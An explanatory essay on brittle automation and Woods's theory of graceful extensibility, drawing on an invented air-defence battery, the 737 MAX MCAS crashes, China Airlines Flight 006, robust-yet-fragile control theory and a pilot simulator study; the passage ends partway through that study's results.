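# Brittle automation in weapon systems and the theory of graceful extensibility

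## What brittleness and graceful extensibility mean

In engineering and safety research, brittleness is a rapid fall or collapse in a system's performance when events push it to or past the limits of what it can handle. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when unexpected events push it toward those limits. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University and a founder of cognitive systems engineering (the study of how people and machines share mental work), introduced the term graceful extensibility in 2015. He has used both ideas to explain failures and recoveries in spaceflight, hospitals, power grids and large software services. They are important for weapons because opponents deliberately look for a weapon's limits, and a weapon that fails can kill the wrong people.

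### An invented air-defence battery

This example and its numbers are invented. An air-defence battery has a radar, a computer, a launcher and a small crew. The computer uses speed, height and path to classify every object on the radar as an airliner, military aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, and in trials it gets 97 of every 100 right. Then an enemy sends jet drones along a civil air route at an airliner's height and speed. The drones leave the route near the base that the battery protects, then dive. The designers had not considered such a flight. The computer labels each drone an airliner, and it needs about two minutes of contrary data before it changes a label.

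The battery's *design envelope* is the range of conditions for which engineers specified, built and tested it: the four classes, the flight profiles in the requirements, and up to forty objects at once. Its *competence envelope*, a phrase Woods (2019) used in slides on complexity, is the range of conditions in which it performs well. The two can differ in either direction. The battery might track slow helicopters well although nobody tested it on them, and it might do badly in sea fog, which the requirements cover but which never occurred during the trial weeks. Engineers can look up the design envelope in a document, but they have to run the system to learn its competence envelope, and they usually learn only part of it.

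Suppose the drones fly at 250 metres a second. If they leave the air route 40 kilometres from the base, they are 160 seconds away, and the computer nearly always corrects its label before they arrive. At 30 kilometres they are 120 seconds away, and the correction comes in time for about half of them. At 25 kilometres it almost never comes in time. The stretch between 40 and 25 kilometres is the *boundary*, where the battery passes out of its competence envelope. Woods wrote in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) that boundaries vary in how sharp they are, whether they move and how well they are understood. The crew do not know that this one exists, and it would move with a software update or a change in the civil route.

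*Brittleness* shows in how steeply performance drops. The enemy changes only the drones' turning point, moving it by 15 kilometres, and the battery goes from recognising nearly all of them to recognising almost none, even though no part has broken.

Suppose the crew now catch on and start checking suspicious airliners by hand, calling civil air-traffic control about each one. They can check four a minute. When two a minute arrive, half of that capacity remains for whatever comes next, which Woods calls capacity for manoeuvre. When eight a minute arrive, the crew have reached *saturation*, meaning that current demands have used up all of the system's capacity to respond. The next drone then goes through unchecked, however well the crew understand the trick. Until saturation, the battery's results may look normal, which is how the two-stage failure that Woods calls decompensation begins.

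A crew with *graceful extensibility* would find a way to stretch. They might ask air-traffic control to empty the route for an hour, borrow checkers from a neighbouring unit, and stop watching a quiet sector of the sky. Woods describes this stretching as a move into a new way of working, with new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. One of his examples is the hospital emergency department, which adapts to changing patient loads and, in the extreme, to a mass-casualty event.

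Woods calls events that press on the boundary "model surprise", meaning that they fall outside the picture of the world on which people built or run the system. Whether an event is a surprise in this sense doesn't depend on how rare it is. A drone raid remains outside the battery's four classes even if one comes every night, whereas those classes may fully cover a missile salvo that comes once in a decade.

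Woods gave two definitions of brittleness in 2016 that may not cover the same failures. The first describes brittleness as a sudden collapse. The second, which he proposed for measurement, defines it as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. One gauges that risk by comparing the remaining capacity for manoeuvre with the demands of current and coming events. The battery's computer fits the first definition but seems not to fit the second, since it has processing power to spare while it mislabels every drone. The second fits only if the crew count as part of the system, because the crew's capacity is what runs out. Woods generally treats people and machines as one system, and this seems right for a weapon with a crew, but it has the awkward consequence that the same machine becomes more or less brittle with the number and skill of the people around it.

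### Four meanings of "resilience"

Woods needed a new term because "resilience" already had too many meanings. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses of the word into four: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Dan Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, a short piece from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a power grid example of each.

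Rebound means recovering from damage and returning to the earlier state. It comes from repair crews who can reach a broken line quickly on the grid. Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances that designers foresaw and modelled, as when a utility installs composite poles so that its lines survive a storm. Eisenberg's example of extensibility is backup generators, which keep things running in a blackout, although nobody would want to depend on them for months. Sustained adaptability is longer-term. A network has it if its structure lets people keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change. Eisenberg's example is the microgrid, a small local network that can support functions the old grid did not have.

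The generator is the least convincing of these. A hospital that buys one for blackouts has foreseen them, which looks like robustness by Woods's definitions. The hospital would show extensibility if the blackout outlasted the fuel and the staff worked out on the spot which wards could share one machine. Because the same equipment can serve either purpose, a list of equipment is poor evidence of graceful extensibility. One has to know what people can do with the equipment when the plan no longer covers the situation.

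The four can also conflict. Eisenberg notes that composite poles stand up better than wooden ones but cost more and make a quick recovery harder, so a utility that chooses them for robustness may lose some rebound. An armoured cabinet for the computer would make the invented battery more robust against shellfire, and a spare radar in a depot would speed its rebound. Neither would help with a drone that flies like an airliner, so a purchaser who asked only for a "resilient" battery could receive both and be no better off against the raid.

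*Graceful degradation*, which is also easy to confuse with graceful extensibility, means a planned, gradual loss of function as parts fail or demands rise. In *Dr. David D. Woods*, an interview in the software magazine Increment, Woods classed it as robustness: engineers who understand a threat can build a system to keep working, or to work in a "gracefully degrading mode", when that threat arrives. If the battery's radar has four panels and loses one, it still covers three quarters of the sky because engineers designed it to. Graceful extensibility concerns threats that nobody understood in advance, and it adds capacity rather than managing a loss. A system can easily have one without the other. With a panel gone, the battery would degrade as designed but would still label every drone in its remaining coverage an airliner.

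### Where the idea came from

Woods came to the idea by studying accidents and workplaces. *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015), a set of slides covering 35 years of work on automation, includes a timeline that starts around the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and runs through industrial control, expert systems, airline cockpits, operating theatres and space missions. It lists "brittle machines" as an early research finding. In the slides, operators ask what the automation is doing, why, and how to make it stop, while developers answer that the system performed as designed and the humans behaved erratically. In the invented case, both groups would be telling the truth, because the battery's computer did perform as designed.

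Woods began developing resilience engineering between 2000 and 2003, after several NASA accidents. The field studies how organisations keep risky systems working when events don't go to plan. Hospitals became one of its main sources of evidence. The studies Woods drew on in 2016 include one of how intensive-care teams cope as beds and staff run short, and another of how hospital units protect themselves from overload, sometimes making things worse for neighbouring units.

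These studies led Woods to claim, in several places, that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than that brittleness would suggest because people in various roles see trouble coming and fill the gaps. *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, the abstract of a lecture he gave to control engineers, calls some of these people the "ad hoc source" of the graceful extensibility that the designers left out. If he is right, a good operating record is poor evidence of a machine's own limits. Managers who see only the record may also cut the staff or the slack that produced it.

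The evidence for the claim is mainly case studies. Woods cites some in which people built up graceful extensibility to make up for growing brittleness, and others in which an organisation lost it and failed. Such studies can show how the mechanism works, but not what share of automated systems is brittle or how brittle they are. The claim is also hard to refute from outcomes alone, because frequent failures would count as evidence of brittleness and rare failures as evidence that people were compensating for it. Testing it requires observing people at work, as the hospital researchers did.

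Woods argues that better technology cannot eliminate brittleness, because every system has finite resources and operates in a changing world. A better machine has a wider envelope, but that envelope still has a boundary. He is answering an older objection that brittleness is a passing stage. He reports that since 1987, when he began to warn about the problem, others have played it down on the grounds that the next advance in artificial intelligence, algorithms or control theory would remove it. His slides sum up this attitude with a slogan dated 1984: "A little more technology will be enough, this time." Woods's logic is hard to fault, but how much the remaining brittleness matters in practice depends on how often events reach the wider boundary and how sharply performance drops when they do, which cannot be inferred from finite resources alone.

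### The Defense Science Board's 2012 report

The idea entered American defence policy through *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, and the Department of Defense (DoD) does not have to follow its advice. The task force's main conclusion was that the armed services used proven automation, such as automatic take-off and landing, too little. It gave brittleness as one reason why the benefits of autonomy had fallen short. It said that current designs, and current methods of adding autonomy, could produce brittle platforms with new ways to fail, and it linked such failures to deaths from friendly fire.

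The task force explained the mechanism as a trade-off between optimality and resilience. An algorithm is optimal only for situations that its designers understood or modelled completely. Adding one gives more precise results in those situations but can leave the whole system less able to adapt outside them. A new capability also encourages commanders to pursue new goals by operating close to its limits, which leaves no margin. The task force's warning signs included occasional surprising breakdowns and higher staff and training costs than the programme had promised.

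Its worked example concerned surveillance drones. Planners had expected to keep 20 continuous patrols, or "orbits", in the air. Demand grew to 85, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The services had met each shortfall in the machines by adding staff. This form of brittleness, a growing need for staff, is very different from the sudden collapse in Woods's definition, but the two are connected. If the extra people are what keeps a system inside its competence envelope, their number roughly indicates how far the machine falls short on its own.

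The task force called for a "formal measure of brittleness", which implies that its members knew of none they thought adequate. They also had little evidence about performance under attack, so what they wrote about jamming and cyber-attack was a forecast. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the services fielded it. According to the covering letter, "most experience" so far came from benign settings in which nobody contested American control of the air; the body of the report says "all".

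Woods was one of the task force's ten members, under two co-chairs, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory. The report's passage on brittle platforms cites a 2006 book by Woods and Erik Hollnagel, and another passage borrows the "a little more technology" slogan and cites a 1997 chapter he co-wrote. Murphy had also written with him about rules for responsible robotics. The report is therefore weak as independent confirmation of his ideas. It still carries some weight because the other members, who included retired senior officers and people from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, put their names to its finding of brittleness in many current designs.

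### What weapons automate, and what surprises them

The Defense Science Board treated autonomy as any capability that people delegate to a machine, so a single weapon can be automatic in some functions and manual in others. Four functions matter most. *Navigation* establishes where the weapon is and steers it, often using satellite signals. *Detection* separates a possible object from the background in data from a radar, camera or other sensor. *Classification* assigns the object to a type, and perhaps to a side. *Engagement* covers aiming, timing and release, with or without a person's approval.

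Each function has its own boundary, and an error in one passes to the next. In the hypothetical battery, the radar detected every drone, but classification failed, so the launcher had no targets even though it worked perfectly. If the system had instead classified an airliner as a missile, the same launcher would have killed everyone on board. Unless people step in, the weapon performs well only in conditions where every function it depends on does.

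Surprises for these functions come from three main sources. In *deception*, an opponent corrupts what the sensors receive. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one that looks real. With *new tactics*, the signals are genuine but the opponent's behaviour has changed, so a correct measurement leads to a wrong conclusion. *Unfamiliar surroundings*, such as terrain, weather or civilian traffic unlike anything in the design data, may be enough even without an opponent. These sources mix in practice, as with the drones on the air route, which combine a new tactic with a disguise.

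Surprises can also come from a weapon's own side. The task force found that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had used unmanned systems in ways no engineer had anticipated, often with great success, but also that such systems are often brittle when people put them to new uses. Unlike a storm that breaks a weak pole, an enemy who has found the 25-kilometre turn can choose to use it again the next night.

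## Why automation fails when its model no longer fits

Every automated system works from a model of the world, which may be a set of equations, a list of categories or a few thresholds in software. In the hypothetical battery, the model consisted of the four classes, and the computer mislabelled every drone even though it worked as designed.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, and David Woods call this kind of automation *literal-minded*. Their paper *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, defines a literal-minded system as one that can't detect whether its model matches the world it is in. Actions that suit the model may be disastrous in that world.

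Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned in 1950 that a decision-making machine that could not learn would be completely literal-minded. He worried about people handing decisions to a machine before examining the rules it would follow. The ability to learn didn't reassure him, because nothing would oblige a learning machine to decide as people would. Dekker and Woods describe a narrower fault, in which a machine can follow rules that everyone approves of and still do damage because its model of the situation is false.

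Many literal-minded machines are harmless. If a thermostat in direct sunlight leaves the heating off in a cold room, someone notices and turns it up. The danger depends on three other properties, which Woods and Sarter (1998) identified in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* from what pilots and instructors told them about modern cockpits. *Strong* automation acts without immediate human instruction and has enough authority to change the outcome. *Silent* automation gives people little usable feedback about what it is doing or will do next. If automation is *difficult to direct*, people cannot easily correct it while it keeps working, and may have to choose between leaving it alone and doing the whole job by hand.

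Automation can provide feedback that is of little use. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from *observability*, which concerns the mental work needed to interpret the data. For example, a small label on a cockpit display may change when the autopilot changes mode, but a busy pilot can easily miss it. In their simulator studies and incident reports, crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off. Sometimes that left too little time to recover.

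### The Boeing 737 MAX

Dekker and Woods examine two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep nose-up angles they tended to push the nose further up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. A small vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. Too high an angle can make a wing stall, so lowering the nose was sensible when the reading was correct.

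Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft that vane read about 21 degrees too high, an error that Indonesian investigators traced to an earlier repair. On the Ethiopian aircraft the reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the other vane showed about 15. In both cases MCAS responded as its designers intended for a dangerous angle of attack, but neither aircraft was at one. MCAS didn't compare the two vanes, which could have exposed the error.

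A single MCAS activation could also move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds, about half of its nose-down travel. Boeing's early design limited this movement to 0.6 degrees and required a second sign of trouble, a high g-force, before MCAS would act. When Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, it raised the limit and dropped the g-force requirement, so one false reading was enough to activate the system.

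The pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS started again if the vane still read high. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The software had no rule for treating the pilots' repeated corrections as evidence that its input might be wrong.

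The false reading made the captain's control column shake, which is the standard stall warning, and set off alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. Wheels beside the pilots' knees turned whenever the tail moved, but they also turn in ordinary flight. The crews had plenty of data but very little of what Woods and Sarter call observability, because they had no indication that MCAS was acting or that a vane had failed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and its alert for disagreement between the vanes worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

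On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew in the same aircraft stopped MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the tail's motor, and landed safely. But those switches also disabled the pilots' electric control of the tail, leaving them a wheel to crank by hand. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but at their speed the force of the air on the tail apparently made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. Woods and Sarter had criticised this kind of all-or-nothing arrangement two decades earlier, because the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help.

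The Ethiopian crew had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the resulting speed made their task harder, so the accident can be described as pilot error as well as bad software. Woods and Sarter reject both descriptions for accidents of this type and treat them as a breakdown in coordination between people and machine. That seems the better account here, since one flight landed safely despite the same false input that preceded a crash the next day.

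### Moving the boundary

Boeing changed MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and stays inactive if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes should prevent the same single false reading from causing a third crash. But if something such as ice affected both vanes alike, the comparison could still miss the error. And when the vanes disagree, the aircraft has to fly without the help MCAS was designed to provide.

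MCAS itself began as a fix for a handling problem. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010), David Alderson of the Naval Postgraduate School and John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, describe a spiral that starts with such fixes. Engineers add control machinery to address a weakness, which makes the system more robust and opens up new uses, but the machinery and the new uses bring weaknesses of their own. Alderson and Doyle see automated control as the main source of the problem, because a controller that normally provides robustness can do extreme harm when it fails or an attacker hijacks it.

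The invented battery could go through the same spiral. Suppose its engineers cut the time the computer needs to change a label from two minutes to 20 seconds. At 250 metres a second, a drone covers only 5 kilometres in that time, so the enemy's turn at 25 kilometres no longer works. But the computer may now relabel an airliner as a threat 20 seconds after it leaves its route to avoid a thunderstorm.

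### Robust yet fragile

Whether this is bad luck or something more general is partly a mathematical question. Under Alderson and Doyle's strict definition, a specified property of a specified system is robust if it stays the same under a specified set of disturbances. The same system can therefore be robust to one set of disturbances and fragile to another, which they call "robust yet fragile".

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* examines how optimisation produces this combination, using a model forest on a square grid where each cell holds a tree or is empty. If a spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. The designer knows where sparks are likely and arranges the empty cells as firebreaks to maximise the yield. The best designs use firebreaks to divide the forest into small patches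 where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare. On a 32 by 32 grid, such designs achieved yields above 0.9, well beyond those of randomly planted forests.

A smaller forest, with invented numbers, illustrates the tradeoff. It has a western and an eastern half of 100 hectares each, and the forester can create twelve plots in total, equal in size within each half. A fire burns only the plot where it starts, and nine fires in ten start in the west. With six plots in each half, every fire burns 16.7 hectares. The forester can lower the average loss by protecting the east less. With nine plots in the west and three in the east, a western fire burns 11.1 hectares and an eastern one 33.3, so the average loss is 0.9 × 11.1 + 0.1 × 33.3 = 13.3 hectares, the lowest possible with twelve plots.

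| Share of fires that start in the west | Average loss with 6 and 6 plots (hectares) | Average loss with 9 and 3 plots (hectares) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 75% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 31.1 |

The tuned plan loses its advantage once a quarter of the fires start in the east, and if the pattern reverses, it loses almost twice as much as the even plan. An arsonist who had a map of the firebreaks would start every fire in the east. If one eastern firebreak also had a gap, a single fire could burn 66.7 hectares. Carlson and Doyle found that their own model was also sensitive to changes in where sparks fell and to flaws in the firebreaks. When sparks fell evenly on a design tuned for concentrated sparks, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak let fire through to the next patch.

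A designer may have to give up less protection against rare events than the tuned forest suggests. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a version of the forest model mathematically. In a two-dimensional forest, the best patch area varies with the density of sparks to the power −2/3, so patches are four times larger where sparks are eight times rarer. They then changed the model to make the designer more averse to large losses. On a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion, while disastrously large fires became much rarer.

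Newman and colleagues only conjectured that such cautious designs would also cope better when the pattern of sparks changes, and they warned that the drawbacks of caution could be greater in other models. The conjecture holds in the small forest, where a design with eight plots in the west and four in the east raises the average loss from 13.3 to 13.8 hectares under the expected pattern but cuts it from 31.1 to 23.8 when the pattern reverses.

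The forest results depend on a designer who optimises for known frequencies. Control theory has a harder limit, Bode's integral formula, which Alderson and Doyle call the most explicit result of the robust-yet-fragile kind. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that a value below 1 means damping and a value above 1 means amplification. For a broad class of linear feedback loops,

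∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω ≥ 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the loop damps disturbances, so it must be positive at other frequencies, where the loop amplifies them. For example, a controller that halves disturbances across one band of frequencies must double them across another band of the same width, or amplify them less across a wider one.

Woods draws a much broader conclusion from this work, that no system can escape brittleness. In support, he has cited a "Robust yet Fragile Theorem" as proven science. Alderson and Doyle, however, describe separate theorems in control, communication and computing, each with its own assumptions, and say that much remains to be done to unite them. Carlson and Doyle also cautioned that their forest model was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

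The mathematics supports Woods's inference but does not prove it. Nobody has shown that a radar classifier obeys anything like Bode's formula, and better technology can improve performance on both common and rare events. For example, a forester with 24 plots, 18 in the west and six in the east, would lose less than under either plan in every row of the table. But the eastern half would still be the weaker one, so an arsonist would still choose it.

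### Doyle's catch

Trials often don't reveal the weak half, even though it is so easy to find on a map. Woods gave one reason in 2016, which he called *Doyle's catch*. Alderson and Doyle had observed that simulation and rapid prototyping have become so powerful that engineers can demonstrate almost anything fairly easily, as long as they make the conditions ideal enough. Real conditions are rarely ideal, so a system needs much more robustness before it performs in the field as it did in the demonstration.

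According to Alderson and Doyle, making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work under real ones. They compare real buildings with those in an online virtual world. A virtual house can have the same rooms as a real one and look much the same on a screen, but its walls need no insulation, drainage or structural strength, so it lacks most of what makes a real house habitable.

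A successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how much work remains. The invented battery's trial score of 97 in 100 is useful for planning against its four classes, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how the battery would handle a drone on an air route. Another thousand trials of the same kind would make the score more precise but add no information about the drone.

Doyle's catch is an observation by experienced engineers rather than a measured law. Alderson and Doyle give no figures for how far performance falls between demonstration and field, and the fall must vary a good deal. It should be small for a machine in a closed factory, where the owner can make the real conditions resemble the test, and larger on a battlefield, where few owners have that control.

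### Can engineering make the remaining failures negligible?

A sceptic could accept that every system has boundaries and still argue that, with enough backup components, data and careful engineering, the remaining failures might be too rare to worry about. Commercial aviation is good evidence for this view. Alderson and Doyle themselves noted in 2010 that the Boeing 777 had flown for more than a decade without a fatality, and its first fatal crash came only in 2013. Ordinary engineering practice could have prevented the worst flaw in MCAS, its reliance on one vane. Newman and colleagues also offer theoretical support, since in their forest model, giving up a few per cent of yield protected against the largest disasters.

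Backup components protect against failing parts but do little about a changed environment, which is why Alderson and Doyle call redundancy "a limited and blunt tool." On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, software crashed the primary computer, and the rocket switched to the backup, which had failed moments earlier for the same reason. The fault lay in code left over from the Ariane 4 that served no purpose at that stage of the flight. Additional computers running the same code would have failed too. Similarly, a second classifier with the same four classes would have agreed with the battery's first one about every drone.

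*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* argues that the risk is growing because organisations can deploy increasingly autonomous systems and are giving them greater authority. Data and careful engineering may make each system more reliable, but total harm can still rise. If engineers cut the failure rate per hour to a tenth and operators then run the automation for twenty times as many hours, the number of failures doubles. Greater authority also makes each failure worse, as it did when Boeing let MCAS move the tail four times as far. Dekker and Woods add that such automation already causes outages, financial losses and fatal accidents in several fields.

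Woods has also pointed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas energy system in 2021 as signs that technical progress hasn't ended brittleness. These are weaker evidence that automation fails when its model no longer fits, because both involved large organisations and ageing or exposed physical equipment, and neither was mainly a case of a machine acting on an incorrect model.

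A stronger reply is Woods's claim that a good record is partly due to people compensating for the machine. In aviation, Woods and Sarter found what they called a "funnel" of evidence. Simulator studies revealed many breakdowns between crews and cockpit automation. Similar breakdowns occurred occasionally in ordinary operations, mostly without serious consequences, and only a few contributed to accidents. They credited much of the difference to the expertise of crews, who knew workarounds and avoided features they distrusted. They also thought serious trouble usually required several unfavourable circumstances at once, which supports the sceptic.

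None of these replies shows how often literal-minded automation fails, so they can't refute the sceptic in every field. The objection may hold for a lift or a factory robot, where conditions change slowly and experience accumulates. It largely holds for airliners too, because airlines make millions of flights a year and investigators share what they learn from crashes. But an enemy gains by finding a way around a repair to an air-defence battery, whereas no one gains by getting around Boeing's repair to MCAS, so past raids may be a poor guide to the next one. The same difficulty applies to learned models given scenes unlike their training data, and it has contributed to accidents with real weapons.

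## How compensation hides an approaching failure

In the 737 MAX crashes, the automation did harm from its first activation. Automation can also lead to an accident by working well for a time. If it cancels the effects of a growing problem, the people in charge see normal results until the automation has no capacity left, and then they face the whole problem at once. This two-stage pattern of successful compensation followed by collapse is called *decompensation*.

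The term "compensation" comes from medicine. When someone bleeds heavily, the body compensates by raising the heart rate and tightening blood vessels in the skin and limbs, which keeps blood pressure close to normal. In a healthy adult this can work until roughly 30 per cent of the blood is lost, after which the pressure drops quickly. A nurse who checks only the blood pressure may think the patient is stable, when the pulse and cold skin would show how hard the body is working to keep the pressure up.

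*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat, 2011) applies the idea to organisations, with illustrations from urban firefighting and crisis management. It lists decompensation alongside two other patterns, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck in outdated behaviour. It says a system decompensates when it exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. In a hypothetical fire, a commander contains the spread by sending in one crew after another, and the fire looks much the same from the street whether six crews remain in reserve or one.

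The second stage is often faster than the first because the collapse reinforces itself. Low blood pressure reduces blood flow to the heart, which makes the heart less able to restore the pressure, and a fire that escapes its cordon has more to burn.

### A controller that can cancel ten units

Suppose a controller has to keep an aircraft's heading on target. A disturbance starts at zero and grows by 2 units a minute, so after t minutes it is 2t. The controller can cancel at most 10 units, so the error, meaning the part it fails to cancel, is zero for the first 5 minutes and 2t − 10 after that.

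| Minute | Disturbance | Controller's effort | Error | Reserve left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 5.5 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| 7 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0% |

An alarm set to sound at an error of 1 goes off at 5.5 minutes, half a minute after the reserve runs out. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 only brings the alarm forward to 5.05 minutes, and no threshold could make it sound before minute 5, because until then there is no error to detect. Monitoring the controller's effort gives a warning that monitoring only the outcome would miss. An alarm set to sound when 30 per cent of the reserve remains goes off at 3.5 minutes, a minute and a half before saturation.

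The hidden disturbance also makes it harder for a person to take over. Someone who hears the error alarm at 5.5 minutes and switches the controller off sees an error of 1 but must handle a disturbance of 11. Even at minute 4, when the error is still zero, switching off the controller would release 8 units of disturbance at once.

Many real controllers leave a small error that grows with the disturbance, so the outcome does contain a faint signal, although normal variation may hide it. A gust that uses up 8 units and passes would set off a false reserve alarm. Making the alarm wait 30 seconds to filter out gusts would cut the warning from 90 seconds to 60. If the disturbance grew by 6 units a minute instead of 2, even an alarm with no delay would sound only 30 seconds before saturation.

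The most serious problem with a reserve alarm is that it depends on knowing the controller's limit. Suppose wear has cut the controller's real capacity to 6 units, but the alarm is still set for 10. The controller saturates at 3 minutes, its effort never reaches the alarm threshold of 7, and the reserve alarm never sounds. The error alarm still goes off at 3.5 minutes, so a sensible designer would keep both.

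### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board lost power in one of its four engines. It was cruising at about 41,000 feet, some 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco. In its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data from the flight data recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

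The automatic throttle had reduced thrust in light turbulence and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outermost one on the right did not, and about 90 seconds later it lost more power. With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll. It did not control the rudder, the tail surface that pilots normally use against uneven thrust.

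| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:11:05 | centred | level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | still close to the limit | level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

For two and a half minutes, the autopilot held the aircraft's height and kept it in a slight, steady bank while the wheel moved further from the centre. The autopilot then reached its limit, and just over a minute later the aircraft was almost on its side.

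In the numerical example only the disturbance changed, but on Flight 006 the autopilot's capacity was also shrinking. The aircraft slowed from 251 to 225 knots while the engine was failing. Because aerodynamic forces vary with the square of speed, the same wheel position produced about a fifth less rolling force.

The crew knew that the engine had flamed out, because the flight engineer had told the captain, and they were busy trying to restart it, working through a checklist and requesting a lower altitude. They apparently did not know how little more the autopilot could correct. The aircraft was losing speed, so the captain switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster, which also removed the leftward correction. The first officer remembered seeing a slight bank to the right before the autopilot was switched off. According to the recorder, the bank had already reached about 64 degrees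 when the control wheel started back to the centre.

The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. When the horizon lines on the instruments swung round, the first officer thought his display and the captain's had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had come out of cloud and he could see the real horizon. The force of the air had torn large pieces off the tail, and two people had serious injuries, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco.

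The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The record partly supports this, because the wheel was turning in front of him and his display showed the airspeed dropping. But he had no alarm to indicate that the autopilot was near its limit, and interpreting the wheel's position required attention that he was giving to the engine. The case fits Woods and Sarter's distinction between available data and observability.

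When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft still had control capacity left. The captain had not touched the rudder before he lost control, and the recorder later showed the wheel as far as 59 degrees from the centre, past the autopilot's limit of 22.9. Someone who understood the wheel's position at 10:13:43 could probably have kept the aircraft level. It is less certain that an alarm would have led this crew to do so, because they had already missed other signs.

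### An experiment with twenty pilots

Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, looked for the same effect in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propeller engines. Each pilot encountered two slowly developing faults, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. Four other flights, two of them with blocked air-pressure sensors, made the faults harder to anticipate. The researchers told the pilots they were judging the simulator's realism, asked them to talk as if to a co-pilot, and timed how long they took to mention a problem.

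In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds, and the reading on an engine gauge started to drop at once. The autopilot held the heading by gradually turning the control wheel to the right, up to 30 degrees. If the pilot did nothing, the aircraft went into a spin after 72 seconds.

In the other scenario, ice weakened the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, so the nose tended to rise. The autopilot held it down by pushing the control column forward, but the column ran out of travel after 92 seconds. If the pilot did not intervene, the aircraft then stalled. No instrument showed the ice, but the simulator had "back-driven" controls, which move as the autopilot steers, so a pilot could see and feel the autopilot's inputs.

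The researchers expected pilots to notice both faults sooner when flying by hand, since they would have to make the corrections themselves.

| Fault | Average time to notice, autopilot | Average time to notice, by hand | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.75 seconds | 0.888 |
| Icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds | 0.058 |

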